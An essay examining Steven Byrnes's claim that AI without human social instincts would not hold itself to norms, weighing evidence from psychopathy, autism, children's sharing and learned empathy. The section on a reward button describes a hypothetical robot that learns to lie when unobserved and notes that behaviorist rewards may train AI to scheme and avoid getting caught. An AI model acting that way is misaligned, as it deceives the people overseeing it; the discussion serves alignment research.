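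It matters a great deal who the observer is. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy the norms of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds. Byrnes used to think that people want admiration from others in proportion to how much they admire them. He now thinks it matters more how much people feel is at stake, so a boss whom Nina only mildly likes could influence her almost as much as Rosa does. The mechanism doesn't favour honesty over other norms. If Rosa had been proud of how much she could overcharge people, Nina would probably have learned to be proud of that.

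The habit then affects how Nina thinks of herself. The thought "I am someone who lies to customers" is about how she looks from outside, so it brings to mind other people's opinions in a way that "The customer is waiting" does not. Byrnes argues that people regard a desire as truly their own when it seems good in thoughts about how they look from outside. His example is a person who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. Among friends who admire walkers, this person will feel that they really want to walk and that reading is a bad habit they give in to. Among bookish friends, this person will feel the opposite.

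Nina likewise wants to be honest with people and wants to avoid awkward conversations. Because of the people she has spent time with, she regards the first as what she really wants and the second as a weakness. She would gladly take a course in handling difficult conversations but would refuse a pill that let her lie without minding. Nina now has a first-person preference about deception. She also has a preference about her own preferences, which makes her honesty harder to weaken.

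Rosa may have died by the time Nina has her own garage, but Nina still feels a small glow when she tells the customer that he only needs new oil. On Byrnes's account, this glow is pride, which Approval Reward produces when she thinks about how she would look to people she admires. Those people need not be able to find out what she did, or even exist. Byrnes notes that people can care how they would appear to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Someone who tries to live up to a cartoon hero doesn't try to brainwash the hero into liking them, which suggests that their motive is more than a plan for getting approval.

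He has also examined his own honesty. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures himself getting caught, which looks more like fear than pride. But he notices that he minds being caught even in lies that the other person wouldn't care about, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is sure he is right. He concludes that he mostly cares about being honest and correct. This is one man's introspection, and he says he is more scrupulous about honesty than average.

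Byrnes himself identifies a weak point in the story about Nina. Every time Rosa smiled at her for being honest, Nina was also *coming across* as honest. Byrnes thinks that coming across as honest is the easier lesson to learn, because the impression you make best predicts how the other person will react. He therefore doubts the "person-first" route to pride, in which somebody adopts a standard because people they admire hold it. He has more hope for a "desire-first" route. A man who loves wine may admire other wine lovers for that reason, and so come to take pride in being one. Byrnes suspects that his own honesty began with hating to be confused and delighting in understanding things, which he then wanted to share. If he is right, Rosa's approval may not have been enough to make Nina honest in private, and she may have needed to already like getting things right.

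Evolutionary psychologists explain the purpose of pride differently. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Pride* notes that our foraging ancestors' survival depended on how much others valued them, since that affected who would help them. It suggests that pride may be the brain's estimate of how much other people will value an act, felt while the person is deciding what to do. This would explain why pride can come before anyone has seen the act. But if the estimate were accurate, Nina should feel no pride when she is certain that nobody will ever know. If she still does, either the estimate is crude or, as Byrnes thinks, she is not estimating real consequences at all.

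### Why a reward button would teach something else

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes considers whether engineers could supply approval as a reward by having somebody watch a robot and secretly press a reward button whenever they notice it following a rule. The button has to be secret because a robot that could see it would come to want it pressed, and would eventually grab it. Byrnes thinks that a robot trained this way would only want people to *notice* it following rules, rather than be proud of following them, and that it would be ruthless and deceptive underneath.

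Suppose the robot works at the front desk of Nina's garage, the rule is honesty, and the robot starts out with some liking for honesty. On Monday it tells a customer the truth while its supervisor is watching, and she presses the button. On Tuesday it tells the truth while she is at lunch, and nothing happens. On Wednesday it tells a lie that she believes, and she presses the button again. The robot will predict the reward correctly on all three days if it expects a reward for seeming honest to its supervisor, but only on Monday if it expects a reward for honesty.

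According to *Social drives 1*, a learner soon unlearns any desire that doesn't match a real pattern in the rewards, so the robot's liking for honesty will give way to a liking for seeming honest. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes the general problem that continued learning tends to fit an AI's motives too closely to its reward function, including the function's mistakes. Byrnes doubts that the robot would acquire the liking for honesty even briefly.

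He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), he extends his worry about labels to all such functions, which may teach an AI only to avoid getting caught. (RL, or reinforcement learning, trains an agent through rewards.) He counts almost every reward function in the published research as behaviorist, including those that score a chatbot's replies. One exception is a curiosity reward, which rewards an agent for encountering something new to it and so depends on what the agent has already learned.

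Approval Reward is another exception, because it responds to what a person is thinking. If Nina tells the truth while everyone else is at lunch, the thought of how this would look to Rosa rewards her immediately. If she plans a lie that nobody could discover, imagining herself telling it feels bad before she speaks. The robot gets no reward signal in either case, because its supervisor can press the button only in response to what she sees.

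A reward for thoughts can also give someone a reason to care which desires they have. Ordinarily, wanting to cheat customers matters only if it leads you to cheat them. But if your friends could read your mind, you would lose their good opinion just by wanting to. Nina's friends can't read her mind, but her reward function responds to her thoughts, so the thought "I would love to cheat this man" is unpleasant in itself. The robot doesn't find any of its desires unpleasant in this way, so it has no reason to object to wanting to deceive people, as long as the deception works.

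This difference is real, but it may be smaller than Byrnes's contrast suggests. Nina has also told lies that nobody discovered, and the predictors inside her reward function learn from experience, so we might expect them to learn that secret lies do no harm. Byrnes's 2024 proposal partly answers this by having the predictors learn only while a person is attending to real signals from the senses or the body. Nina can therefore imagine Rosa's disappointment many times without the feeling wearing off. But Byrnes is still unsure whether pride can last indefinitely without some real approval and disapproval. He notes that people often start to behave badly or erratically when they live in isolation or have unchecked power over others. If pride does need real approval and disapproval to last, Nina differs from the robot mainly in that she unlearns more slowly.

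Engineers might one day give an AI something like Approval Reward. Byrnes says they would need to identify the AI's concepts of human feelings, make sure the AI uses those concepts when it thinks about people, and connect them to its reward function. He has rough ideas for each of these, but says nobody yet knows how to do it.

### Why people punish liars

Nina also gets angry when she hears that another garage has been cheating people. One of Byrnes's readers objected that Approval Reward explains following a norm better than enforcing it. If people admire honesty, being honest will win their approval. But punishing a liar will win their approval only if they see it as a sign that you value honesty, which requires them to already know that people punish what they dislike. In a group where nobody had ever punished anyone, Approval Reward would give nobody a reason to start.

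The reader accepted that sympathy could start the process when someone is hurt, because caring about the victim gives you a reason to stop the culprit. But people also punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong clothes, and sympathy doesn't explain that.

Byrnes answered with a theory in two steps. The first step does not require norms. Alice wants pizza for dinner and her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. By arguing for sushi, Beth makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy. Alice gets angry and wants to hurt her because of the two rewards on the enemy side of the table.

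In the second step, everybody notices that people get angry at those who do things they dislike, and so treats anger as a sign of what a person values. Suppose Carol admires Doris, and Doris cares about honesty. If Carol gets angry at Ella for lying, Doris will infer that Carol cares about honesty too. Carol expects this, so she already finds the idea of getting angry at Ella rewarding. The same reasoning works if Doris cares about baggy jeans instead of honesty.

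The reader found this plausible but wanted to know more about how someone comes to count as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked this out in detail. His answer also means that Approval Reward can't start norm enforcement without anger, which he would like to leave out of an AI as far as possible.

An AI with Approval Reward might learn to punish people anyway. People already treat anger at liars as a sign of honesty, so only the second of Byrnes's steps would be necessary. This could be a problem for Byrnes, who would prefer that an AI not intervene when one bystander deceives another. The AI's designers would have to arrange for the people it admires to disapprove of intervening.

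### Other explanations of why people follow norms

Psychologists and philosophers were debating norm-following long before Byrnes, and several of their theories don't rely on Approval Reward. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, sets out what any such theory has to explain. Some people follow a rule only while the police may be watching, like the driver at the stop sign, and a historian may know every rule of life in ancient Sparta without feeling any urge to follow them. But a person who has *internalized* a norm follows it as an end in itself, and has to resist the urge to comply in order to break it. If the argument about AI is right, an AI will be like the historian, or at best like the driver.

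Many researchers think people internalize norms through an inborn system that evolved to handle them. In an influential description by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, the system has two parts. One detects which behaviour people around you require or forbid and infers the rule. The other stores the rule and motivates you to follow it and to punish people who break it. On this theory, Nina became honest because her norm system picked up the rule from the garage and stored it, which could happen without her admiring Rosa or imagining Rosa watching her.

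This supports step 5 in its general form, since an agent without the inborn system could know the same rule and remain like the historian. But it casts doubt on Byrnes's choice of instinct. If Sripada and Stich are right, engineers who copied Approval Reward into an AI would have copied the wrong thing. Suppose Nina had moved to a garage where everyone padded the bills. A system that picks up whatever rule prevails locally should have taught her to pad them too. On Byrnes's theory, she should have stayed honest as long as she cared more about Rosa's opinion than her new colleagues'. The teenagers who ignore forty-year-olds fit Byrnes's theory more easily, although Sripada and Stich could reply that teenagers belong to their own group.

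Kelly also points out that a system for storing rules needs a source of motivation. It might borrow motivation from basic emotions such as anger and disgust, or from other sources, including children's urge to imitate. Or it might have a motive of its own, found nowhere else in the mind. Kelly does not choose between these, but he notes that an urge to imitate would much more easily explain why people follow norms than why they enforce them. The reader found the same gap in Byrnes's theory. Approval Reward could be one of the sources that the norm system borrows from, which would make the two theories compatible.

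The psychologists Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett trace what they call the "sense of should" to the way the brain constantly predicts what will happen next. In their account, wrong predictions use up the body's energy, and other people are among the hardest things to predict. They become easier to predict if you do what they expect, because they then respond in familiar ways. So people feel pressure to meet each other's expectations, even when they have no reputation to gain and no punishment to fear. Nina's customers and colleagues expected her to be honest, and letting them down would have made her working life less predictable.

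This does not necessarily undermine step 5. Modern AIs are prediction machines too, but an AI that predicts well may not try to avoid surprises. In the theory, people avoid surprises because they strain the body, and an AI would avoid them only if its reward function penalized them in some similar way. People also do not always approve of what they expect. If the customers of a notorious garage expect it to cheat them, the pressure to be predictable gives its owner no reason to stop. And a very capable AI could make people easier to predict by controlling them. A general drive to avoid surprise might therefore produce conformity without producing honesty.

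Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, challenges this more directly. She argues that people inherit general learning processes, which many other animals share and which serve many other purposes, but no mental equipment specifically for norms. Children build the rest of their norm psychology, including the ability to think about rules and justify them, by dealing with the people around them. On her view, Nina learned from her parents and teachers how to hold herself to a rule at all, much as she learned to read. If so, an AI with good enough general learning might pick up the same skill.

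Byrnes, replying to a critic who, like Heyes, credited culture with much of our social behaviour, objects to treating culture and instinct as alternatives, since his main claim is that nearly everyone has an inborn motive to follow the norms of their culture, whatever they are. This accounts well for how much norms vary from place to place. It does less to answer Heyes, who thinks culture supplies many of the mechanisms for following norms as well as the norms themselves.

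Heyes has to explain why people adopt the norms they are taught. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is how people began to pass on norms. General learning could then explain how people acquire norms, but only if they find approval rewarding. Babies might be born finding it rewarding, which would give Byrnes most of what his argument needs. Or they might learn to value approval because it tends to come with food and comfort. They would then be in a similar position to the robot with the secret button, and the theory would have to explain why they don't end up caring only about seeming good. An AI that could learn norms as children do might still need something that works for it as approval does for a child.

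The philosophers Evan Westra and Kristin Andrews doubt that there is a single explanation. They define a norm as an observable pattern of behaviour that members of a community maintain together, and leave open the psychology behind it. They think this psychology probably differs between norms and between people. Nina may be honest out of pride, her brother out of habit, and her business partner because she has thought about what customers are owed. Each may queue for some other reason.

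If Westra and Andrews are right, step 5 is true of some people and some norms, while other norms may depend only on imitation, habit or reasoning. An AI could then have some of these routes to self-application without the others. For example, it might pick up norms of politeness by imitation and still have no motive to be honest when lying would benefit it. Byrnes could accept most of this, since he already allows for two routes to pride and for several social drives outside his circuit. But he has to maintain that the norms that matter most for safety, such as honesty when nobody can check, depend on the instincts. None of the rival theories rules this out, but his evidence for it is still mainly everyday observation and a proposed circuit that hasn't been found.

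## What psychopathy, autism and childhood show about the missing step

Some people with psychopathy understand norms well and break them without any sign of guilt. Some autistic people keep strictly to norms although they find people hard to read. Small children say they should share their stickers equally, then keep most of them. These cases offer a way to test step 5 before anyone finds Byrnes's circuit. If social instincts lead people to apply norms to themselves, people with weak social instincts should be less inclined to do so, however well they know the norms. Someone who lacked the instincts and still kept a norm for its own sake, with nobody watching, would be a counterexample.

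### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose traits include superficial charm, dishonesty, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. Psychopaths seem to be the closest human parallel to the AI that plans to lie to Bob, but only if they understand the norms they break. If they don't, they may break them out of ignorance, and we can learn little from them about an agent that understands the norms but isn't moved to follow them.

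Psychologists have often studied this with a task that grew out of Elliot Turiel's work in the 1970s. Participants hear about a child who pushes another off a swing, or who wears pyjamas to school, and say whether it would still be wrong if the school allowed it. By age four, most children say that pushing would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel took this pattern as a sign that children distinguish moral rules from conventions.

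In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders, all in custody for murder or manslaughter. The other offenders drew the usual distinction, but the psychopaths responded to both kinds of act the same way. Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths lack normal moral concepts.

But the psychopaths tended to err by calling even breaches of convention wrong whatever the authorities said, as Levy (2014) notes in *Psychopaths and blame*. This is surprising, because if they thought of morality as a set of rules that authorities hand down, they should have said that pushing is fine once the school permits it. They were prisoners, and may have condemned everything to look reformed.

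To make that strategy harder, *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl, 2012) used a forced-choice version of the task with 109 offenders. Total psychopathy scores did not predict performance, although IQ and some individual components of psychopathy did. Levy objects that the forced choice also made the task easier, and notes that offenders with shallower emotions still did worse. A small deficit may therefore be real.

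The task is also a doubtful measure of moral understanding. Its designers assumed that moral offences are especially serious and that no authority can permit them. Levy objects that pinching someone is less serious than blocking a motorway ramp at rush hour, and that boxers can waive their right not to be punched.

Other tests give similar results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. In some studies, participants decided whether to sacrifice one person to save several. In others, they ranked the reasons that bear on a moral problem. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions and 0.10 with unusual reasoning. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy could account for under 3% of the variation in decisions and 1% in reasoning. The philosopher Larsen cites this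 result to argue that little evidence supports the popular belief that psychopaths have no moral values or can't make moral judgements.

Fear may be an exception. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) reports that psychopathic traits were more closely linked to judgements about frightening people than to judgements about injuring them. How the frightening remarks would have made the participants themselves feel accounted for part of the link. Byrnes's circuit would work in a similar way, because it interprets other people's feelings using concepts a person has learned from their own. Someone who has rarely been afraid would have a poor idea of what is bad about frightening others.

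### Whether they care

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) drew the conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, from tests of 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions, all in the Netherlands. The men read 21 dilemmas, including one about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would kill five people. After each, they answered yes or no to "Would you do this?" All three groups were more willing to cause harm at a distance, for instance by flipping a switch, than with their own hands. The groups did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma. They also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep a promise to a friend or not to steal.

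Fourteen psychopaths are too few to rule out a moderate difference. On four of the eleven dilemmas about hurting one person up close to benefit others, the psychopaths approved of the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. The researchers also based their conclusion about what the men knew on answers about what they would do.

The wording of the question may matter a good deal. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues (2013) gave 102 students dilemmas with two questions, "Is it acceptable to do this?" and "Would you do it?" Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. We would expect this if psychopathic traits weaken the link between judging an act and being disposed to do it. But it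 doesn't fit well with the Dutch result, since Cima and colleagues also asked people whether they would do the act and found no difference.

A later study of offenders may explain the mixed findings. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports no meaningful association between offenders' total psychopathy scores and their moral decisions, but finds that separate components of psychopathy were related to those decisions in different directions, so two groups with the same average score could give quite different answers. Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, likewise found that the components differ in how they relate to perspective-taking and to affective empathy.

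None of these experiments separates reporting a norm from accepting it, and a psychopath who calls theft wrong may be making a detached statement like the meat-eater's. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that tried to separate the two by asking some American participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differed only in what they accept, psychopathy should have been related to the first set of answers and not the second. The results suggested that they differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's. Real psychopaths may therefore be less moved by norms than other people are, and also know them a little less well than the AI in the argument does.

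Cima and colleagues inferred the psychopathic men's lack of caring from their crimes and flat emotional responses, and did not measure it directly. The crimes are weak evidence, because the non-psychopathic offenders had committed murders and sexual offences at least as often and gave the same answers. Whatever social instincts those offenders had did not stop them. Step 5 can allow for this, since it requires only some motive to keep a norm, even if other motives sometimes override it.

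The men also took a standard stress test, in which a person gives a speech and does mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in both comparison groups but not significantly in the psychopaths, so being judged by strangers apparently bothered them less.

Byrnes's account of sociopathy, his term for much the same condition, predicts something like this. He suspects that many sociopaths are born with low physiological arousal, which in his formula for social rewards determines how high the stakes feel. If the stakes never felt higher than 0.1 to Nina, Rosa's delight would give her a reward of 0.1 instead of 0.9, and Rosa's disappointment would hurt just as little. Food would still be as rewarding to her as to anyone, because hunger does not depend on arousal in this way. She could work out exactly what Rosa thinks of liars but would have almost no Approval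 Reward to make her want to be honest.

He also uses the theory to explain the psychologist Martha Stout's observation that sociopaths often try to make people pity them. Most people avoid this because seeming pathetic is unpleasant, but someone with little Approval Reward can seek pity when it's useful without feeling bad about it. Some evidence supports the part of his theory about self-image. Psychologists have found that people with more psychopathic traits care less about being a moral person, regardless of how they judge moral problems.

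Cortisol rises over many minutes, while Byrnes's theory concerns momentary jumps in arousal. The usual checklist for psychopathy also counts lack of remorse and a criminal history toward the score. When researchers use it to select people and then find that those people feel little guilt and break the law, the result partly reflects how they were selected.

An exchange between Byrnes and one of his readers shows how hard the theory is to test on individuals. The reader reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others, but being extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. This combination is odd if one circuit produces both guilt and the wish to be liked. Byrnes suggested that she might feel guilt without noticing it, since she had alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own emotions. She thought this was partly right, but said that she does notice other strong emotions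 and may have learned to suppress guilt because it was so exhausting. Either explanation could be true, but if unnoticed guilt can explain any report of feeling none, testing the theory requires a measure of guilt that does not rely on what people report.

### Conscientious people who find others hard to read

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett disputed the idea that empathy is what makes people moral, which psychopathy seems to support. She pointed out that, like psychopaths, many autistic people have trouble with empathy, in their case because they find it hard to imagine what others think and feel. Yet many are conscientious, and some take their duties more seriously than most people do. They may have to reason out explicitly what others know by intuition, but they want to get it right.

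Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs above all a concern to act on good reasons, a view close to Kant's. On her account, psychopaths lack this concern, which would also explain why they so often wreck their own plans. If she is right, step 5 picks out the wrong requirement, and an AI that cared about acting on good reasons could hold itself to human norms without any social instincts.

The usual reply is that her argument confuses two abilities that people call empathy. She mainly describes difficulty with perspective-taking, and an autistic person may still have plenty of affective empathy. Alice Jones, Essi Viding and colleagues tested this in *Feeling, Caring, Knowing* (2010), with 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Boys with psychopathic tendencies were about as good as the comparison group at working out what other people think, but reported less fear and less concern for victims of aggression.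 Autistic boys had trouble working out what people think, but cared about victims as much as the comparison group did. Blair had already found that autistic children, including those who failed tests of understanding other people's beliefs, draw Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional offences.

Later research has complicated this contrast without reversing it. Geoffrey Bird, Tania Singer and colleagues (2010) scanned autistic and non-autistic adults while someone close to them received a painful shock. A weaker brain response to the other person's pain was associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, rather than with autism. Since alexithymia is more common among autistic people, researchers who don't measure it may wrongly attribute a lack of feeling to autism. On questionnaires, autistic people often report *more* distress at someone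 else's suffering than non-autistic people do. Autistic people also vary a great deal, so their affective empathy is often, but not always, intact.

Strong feeling does not always lead people to help, however. Byrnes gives the example of litter in a park. You may pick up a single piece, but if someone has emptied a skip on the grass, you will probably go and sit somewhere else. Someone who finds another person's distress overwhelming may likewise withdraw, and seem cold to others. Byrnes suspects, without much confidence, that something similar happens with attention, and that some autistic people avoid eye contact because they react to it too strongly. On this view they have social instincts, perhaps unusually strong ones, so their conscientiousness is what step 5 would lead us to expect.

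The rest of Kennett's argument is still useful. Conscientious autistic people follow norms well despite poor perspective-taking, while the psychopathic boys in the 2010 study were good at perspective-taking but cared little. Together these findings are strong evidence against the idea that an AI would become moral by getting better at understanding people. They do not show that a concern for reasons is enough to make someone moral without feelings, because these autistic people usually have both.

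Even if some people are honest purely out of concern for reasons, we would still have to explain where that concern comes from. The philosopher Victoria McGeer, replying to Kennett in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008), suggested that autistic people's moral sense may grow out of a strong need for order. That would also be a human drive, although not an especially social one. An AI's concern for reasons would need a source too, and Kennett's evidence comes entirely from people.

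### Children who say they should share

Most children eventually apply norms to themselves. The slowest part might be learning that a norm binds them as well as everyone else, or they might accept this early and take years to act on it.

Smith, Blake and Harris (2013), in *I Should but I Won't*, tested these possibilities with 102 children aged three to eight at a science museum in Boston. Each child received four scented stickers. Some could put any number in an envelope for a child who would come later, and then said how many another child *should* have shared with them. The rest said how many they themselves should share. In a second experiment, 59 other children predicted how many they would share if they had the chance. The table gives the average number of stickers in each case; two is an equal split.

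| | Ages 3–4 | Ages 5–6 | Ages 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another child should share | 2.40 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| I should share | 1.76 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| I would share | 0.94 | 1.37 | 2.09 |
| Actually shared | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.71 |

At every age, the amounts children thought they and others should share did not differ significantly from an equal split. The gap is therefore between what children think they should share and what they actually share, not between the standards they set for themselves and for others. It closes at around seven or eight, although even then about a quarter of the children gave less than they said another child should.

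The younger children predicted that they would keep more than half of their stickers, and they did, so they weren't simply giving in to temptation at the last moment. Children who did better on two tests of self-control were no more generous once the researchers allowed for age. The younger children also expected other children to share at least equally with them, so a belief that everyone else would keep their stickers doesn't explain why they kept their own.

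The children's explanations did change with age. Asked why they had shared as they did, only 20% of the three- and four-year-olds who gave a clear reason mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81% of the oldest group. Smith and colleagues conclude that children know the norm from early on and gradually give it more weight against their own wishes. They acknowledge that the children may have made up their reasons afterwards. The study is also limited because only eleven of the youngest children had a real chance to share, families who visit this museum are mostly white and well educated, and keeping the stickers required little self-control.

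Three-year-olds agree that the norm of sharing applies to them and can say why, but they still keep the stickers. Byrnes's reader expected an AI to treat the norm against deception the same way. In people, at least, a strong enough motive to follow a norm seems to develop more slowly than the understanding that it applies to them.

Even so, small children seem to have some motive to follow norms. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) invited 104 children aged about three and a half to set up a tea party. Each child chose some items, and then an adult or another child recommended different ones, either as what people are supposed to use or as a personal favourite. The children gave up their own choice more often when they heard a norm than when they heard a preference, even if the norm came from another child, so they were not just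 obeying adults.

This partly answers the ice cream example. Children of this age do not treat a norm as merely a stranger's taste, and some of them act on it when they only have to give up a favourite teacup. By the definition used here, they already apply norms to themselves, but their motive to follow them is too weak to make them give up scented stickers.

Children also infer norms that nobody has stated. In an experiment by Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016), three-year-olds saw someone do something arbitrary with an unfamiliar object. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* (2024) reports that after a single demonstration, the children protested when another individual used the object differently. An observer who only predicts behaviour would be surprised by the second action but would have no reason to object to it.

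The protest in Schmidt's experiment shows what children demand of others, but not what they would demand of themselves. It is still more informative than obedience, because someone who follows a norm may only want to avoid punishment, while someone who defends it with nothing to gain seems to care about it (*The emergence of human prosociality*, 2014). By the age of five, children will even protest at a violation that would have helped them win a game (*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, 2026). Schroeder, Darling and Blake (2025) found in *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* that children also change their own conduct to fit the norms they infer, even after brief exposure to a new setting.

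This eagerness to find rules fits Sripada and Stich's proposed inborn norm system at least as well as it fits Approval Reward, because a three-year-old who objects to how a stranger holds a toy has had little time to admire anyone who holds it properly. The sticker experiment doesn't distinguish between the theories either. Other researchers have found that sharing increases with age even when children choose in private, which is evidence against the idea that older children are only protecting their reputations. But Byrnes expects people to respond to imagined approval too, so he would predict the same increase.

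### From people to a mind without the instincts

No one in these studies entirely lacks social instincts. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, and the psychopaths in the Dutch study averaged 27 on a checklist with a threshold of 26. They also grew up among people who praised and scolded them, and even with a weak response to praise, they could have learned something over twenty years. An AI with no such response might differ more from ordinary people than any psychopath does.

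An AI without social instincts might be less dangerous than a psychopath in some respects. Psychopaths are often impulsive and many are aggressive, which, along with ordinary human appetites, gives them reasons to hurt people that an AI need not share. The AI would break a norm only when doing so served one of its goals, and how often that happened would depend on the goals. But psychopaths also depend on other people for food and company, can be sent to prison, and are on average no smarter than the people they deceive. A very capable AI might not have these limits. So it would be a mistake to conclude from how psychopaths behave that an AI would be either dangerous or safe.

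Moving from step 5 to step 6 raises a more basic difficulty. Even if better studies found that people with weak Approval Reward hardly ever hold themselves to norms in private, this would only show what Approval Reward does in humans, where everything else has evolved to work alongside it. To conclude that an AI would not apply norms to itself, we would also need reason to think that nothing in its design or training could have the same effect. Studies of people can't supply that reason, because everyone in them learned norms with a human mind.

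## Whether empathy would arise from ordinary learning

An AI built without social instincts might still develop empathy through ordinary learning. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Beren Millidge (2023) argued that affective empathy is a side effect of a common way of learning, which mammals use and advanced AIs may well use too. If he is right, an AI could become averse to hurting people without being designed that way, which would cast doubt on step 6 of Byrnes's argument. Byrnes disagrees with Millidge mainly about what happens to a mistaken prediction once the learner has had a chance to notice the mistake.

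### How a prediction could spread to other people

An agent relies on its learned reward model to judge situations it has never been in. This is hard because the world model can be in an enormous number of states, while reward may be a single number, and no animal lives long enough to try every state. The agent has to assume that states similar to painful ones will also be painful.

Millidge's argument depends on which states count as similar. A world model could keep "pain when I have it" and "pain when somebody else has it" as two unrelated concepts, but it would then have to store every such concept at least twice and learn each copy from separate experience. Using one concept of pain and recording whose pain it is takes less storage and less experience. When the agent sees someone burn a hand, its world model therefore enters a state much like the one it was in when the agent burned its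 own. The learned reward model associates that state with punishment, so it predicts punishment again. The agent finds the other person's burn unpleasant, even though its reward function responds only to its own burns.

In Millidge's account, empathy does not arise from perspective-taking. He expects any good predictor to learn to model other minds, since that helps it predict what people will do. His example of an agent with perfect perspective-taking and no empathy is AIXI, a theoretical ideal of a reward-maximising agent. AIXI can work out the exact value of any state it imagines, so it never has to guess from similar cases and cannot mistakenly respond to another's situation as if it were its own.

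Several facts about empathy fit this account. People empathise more with members of their own group than with outsiders, and more with species closely related to ours than with distant ones, as we would expect if empathy depends on similarity. Empathy also seems to be widespread among animals. Millidge cites an experiment in which rats stopped pulling a lever for food when doing so also gave another rat a painful shock.

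But Byrnes's circuit, which has inborn detectors and distinguishes friends from enemies, predicts much the same. It also explains spite more easily. If the agent's feelings about its own pain just generalize to other people's pain, they should be weaker but still unpleasant, and generalization alone would not make a rival's pain pleasant.

Millidge describes a brain-recording study of adolescents who had grown up amid the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. He reports that both Jewish Israelis and Palestinian Arabs showed an initial burst of empathy for people on either side. A moment later, their response to the other side fell and their response to their own side grew. The initial burst looks like the automatic effect he describes. Yet these adolescents had already seen many people get hurt without feeling any physical pain themselves, and their brains had not learned to stop responding.

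### What happens when the predicted reward does not come

An invented example shows why this is a puzzle. Suppose an agent predicts reward by adding up weighted features, as the simple scorer did with deception, and its features are "food eaten" and "it is me". It has always eaten alone, and each meal has given it a reward of 1. Both features were present every time, so any two weights that add up to 1 will fit. If the agent learns the smallest weights that fit, each will be 0.5.

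Then the agent sees another agent about to eat. Only the "food eaten" feature is present, so it predicts a reward of 0.5 and is pleased, which is Millidge's effect. But the other agent finishes the meal and no reward arrives. The weights must now fit both a reward of 1 for eating and a reward of 0 for watching another agent eat. Only a weight of 0 for "food eaten" and 1 for "it is me" fits both, so the next time the agent watches another agent eat, it will predict 0 and feel nothing.

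Byrnes raised this objection in the comments on Millidge's essay, with chocolate as the example, and developed it in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). Tofu and feta look alike, and you can pick up either with a fork. A child who loves tofu may be glad to see feta for the first time, but only until the first bite, and no adult likes feta because they like tofu. Byrnes then compares eating tofu yourself with watching your friend Ahmed eat it. Someone eats tofu in both cases, but you only taste it, stop being hungry, or need to chew when you eat it yourself. A world model that couldn't distinguish the two cases would be useless even for eating lunch, and if it can distinguish them, the learned reward model can assign them different values.

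A reader objected that the comparison with feta was unfair, because someone who enjoys sliding a fork into tofu will reasonably expect to enjoy sliding it into feta. Byrnes agreed, but said this is only because the reason for the pleasure also applies to feta. If someone picks up tofu because they like its taste, the similar feel of the fork gives them no reason to want feta. He thinks brains are good at keeping track of such reasons. Seeing Ahmed get punched might remind someone with no social instincts of being punched, but they dislike being punched because it hurts. The punch to Ahmed doesn't hurt them, so it wouldn't bother them.

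Byrnes accepts part of Millidge's account. He agrees that a baby who likes hugs may briefly enjoy seeing somebody else get one, until its learned reward model adjusts. He also agrees that some concepts stay shared between self and others, so that thinking about someone else's happiness will always activate some of the same neurons as being happy yourself. His own proposed circuit relies on this. He denies only that the shared concepts provide a lasting motive by themselves.

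### What could stop the correction

Adults do have empathy, so either it never came from a mistaken prediction or something keeps the mistake from being corrected. The learner may be too simple to correct it. With the corrected weights in the example, the agent predicts a reward of 1 for itself even when its plate is empty. Once it has had an empty plate a few times, it has three facts to fit, and no pair of weights fits them all. A weight of one third on each feature gives the lowest total squared error.

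| What the agent has experienced | Weights on "food eaten" and "it is me" | Predicted reward from watching another eat |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eating; watching another eat | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Eating; watching another eat; going without food | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

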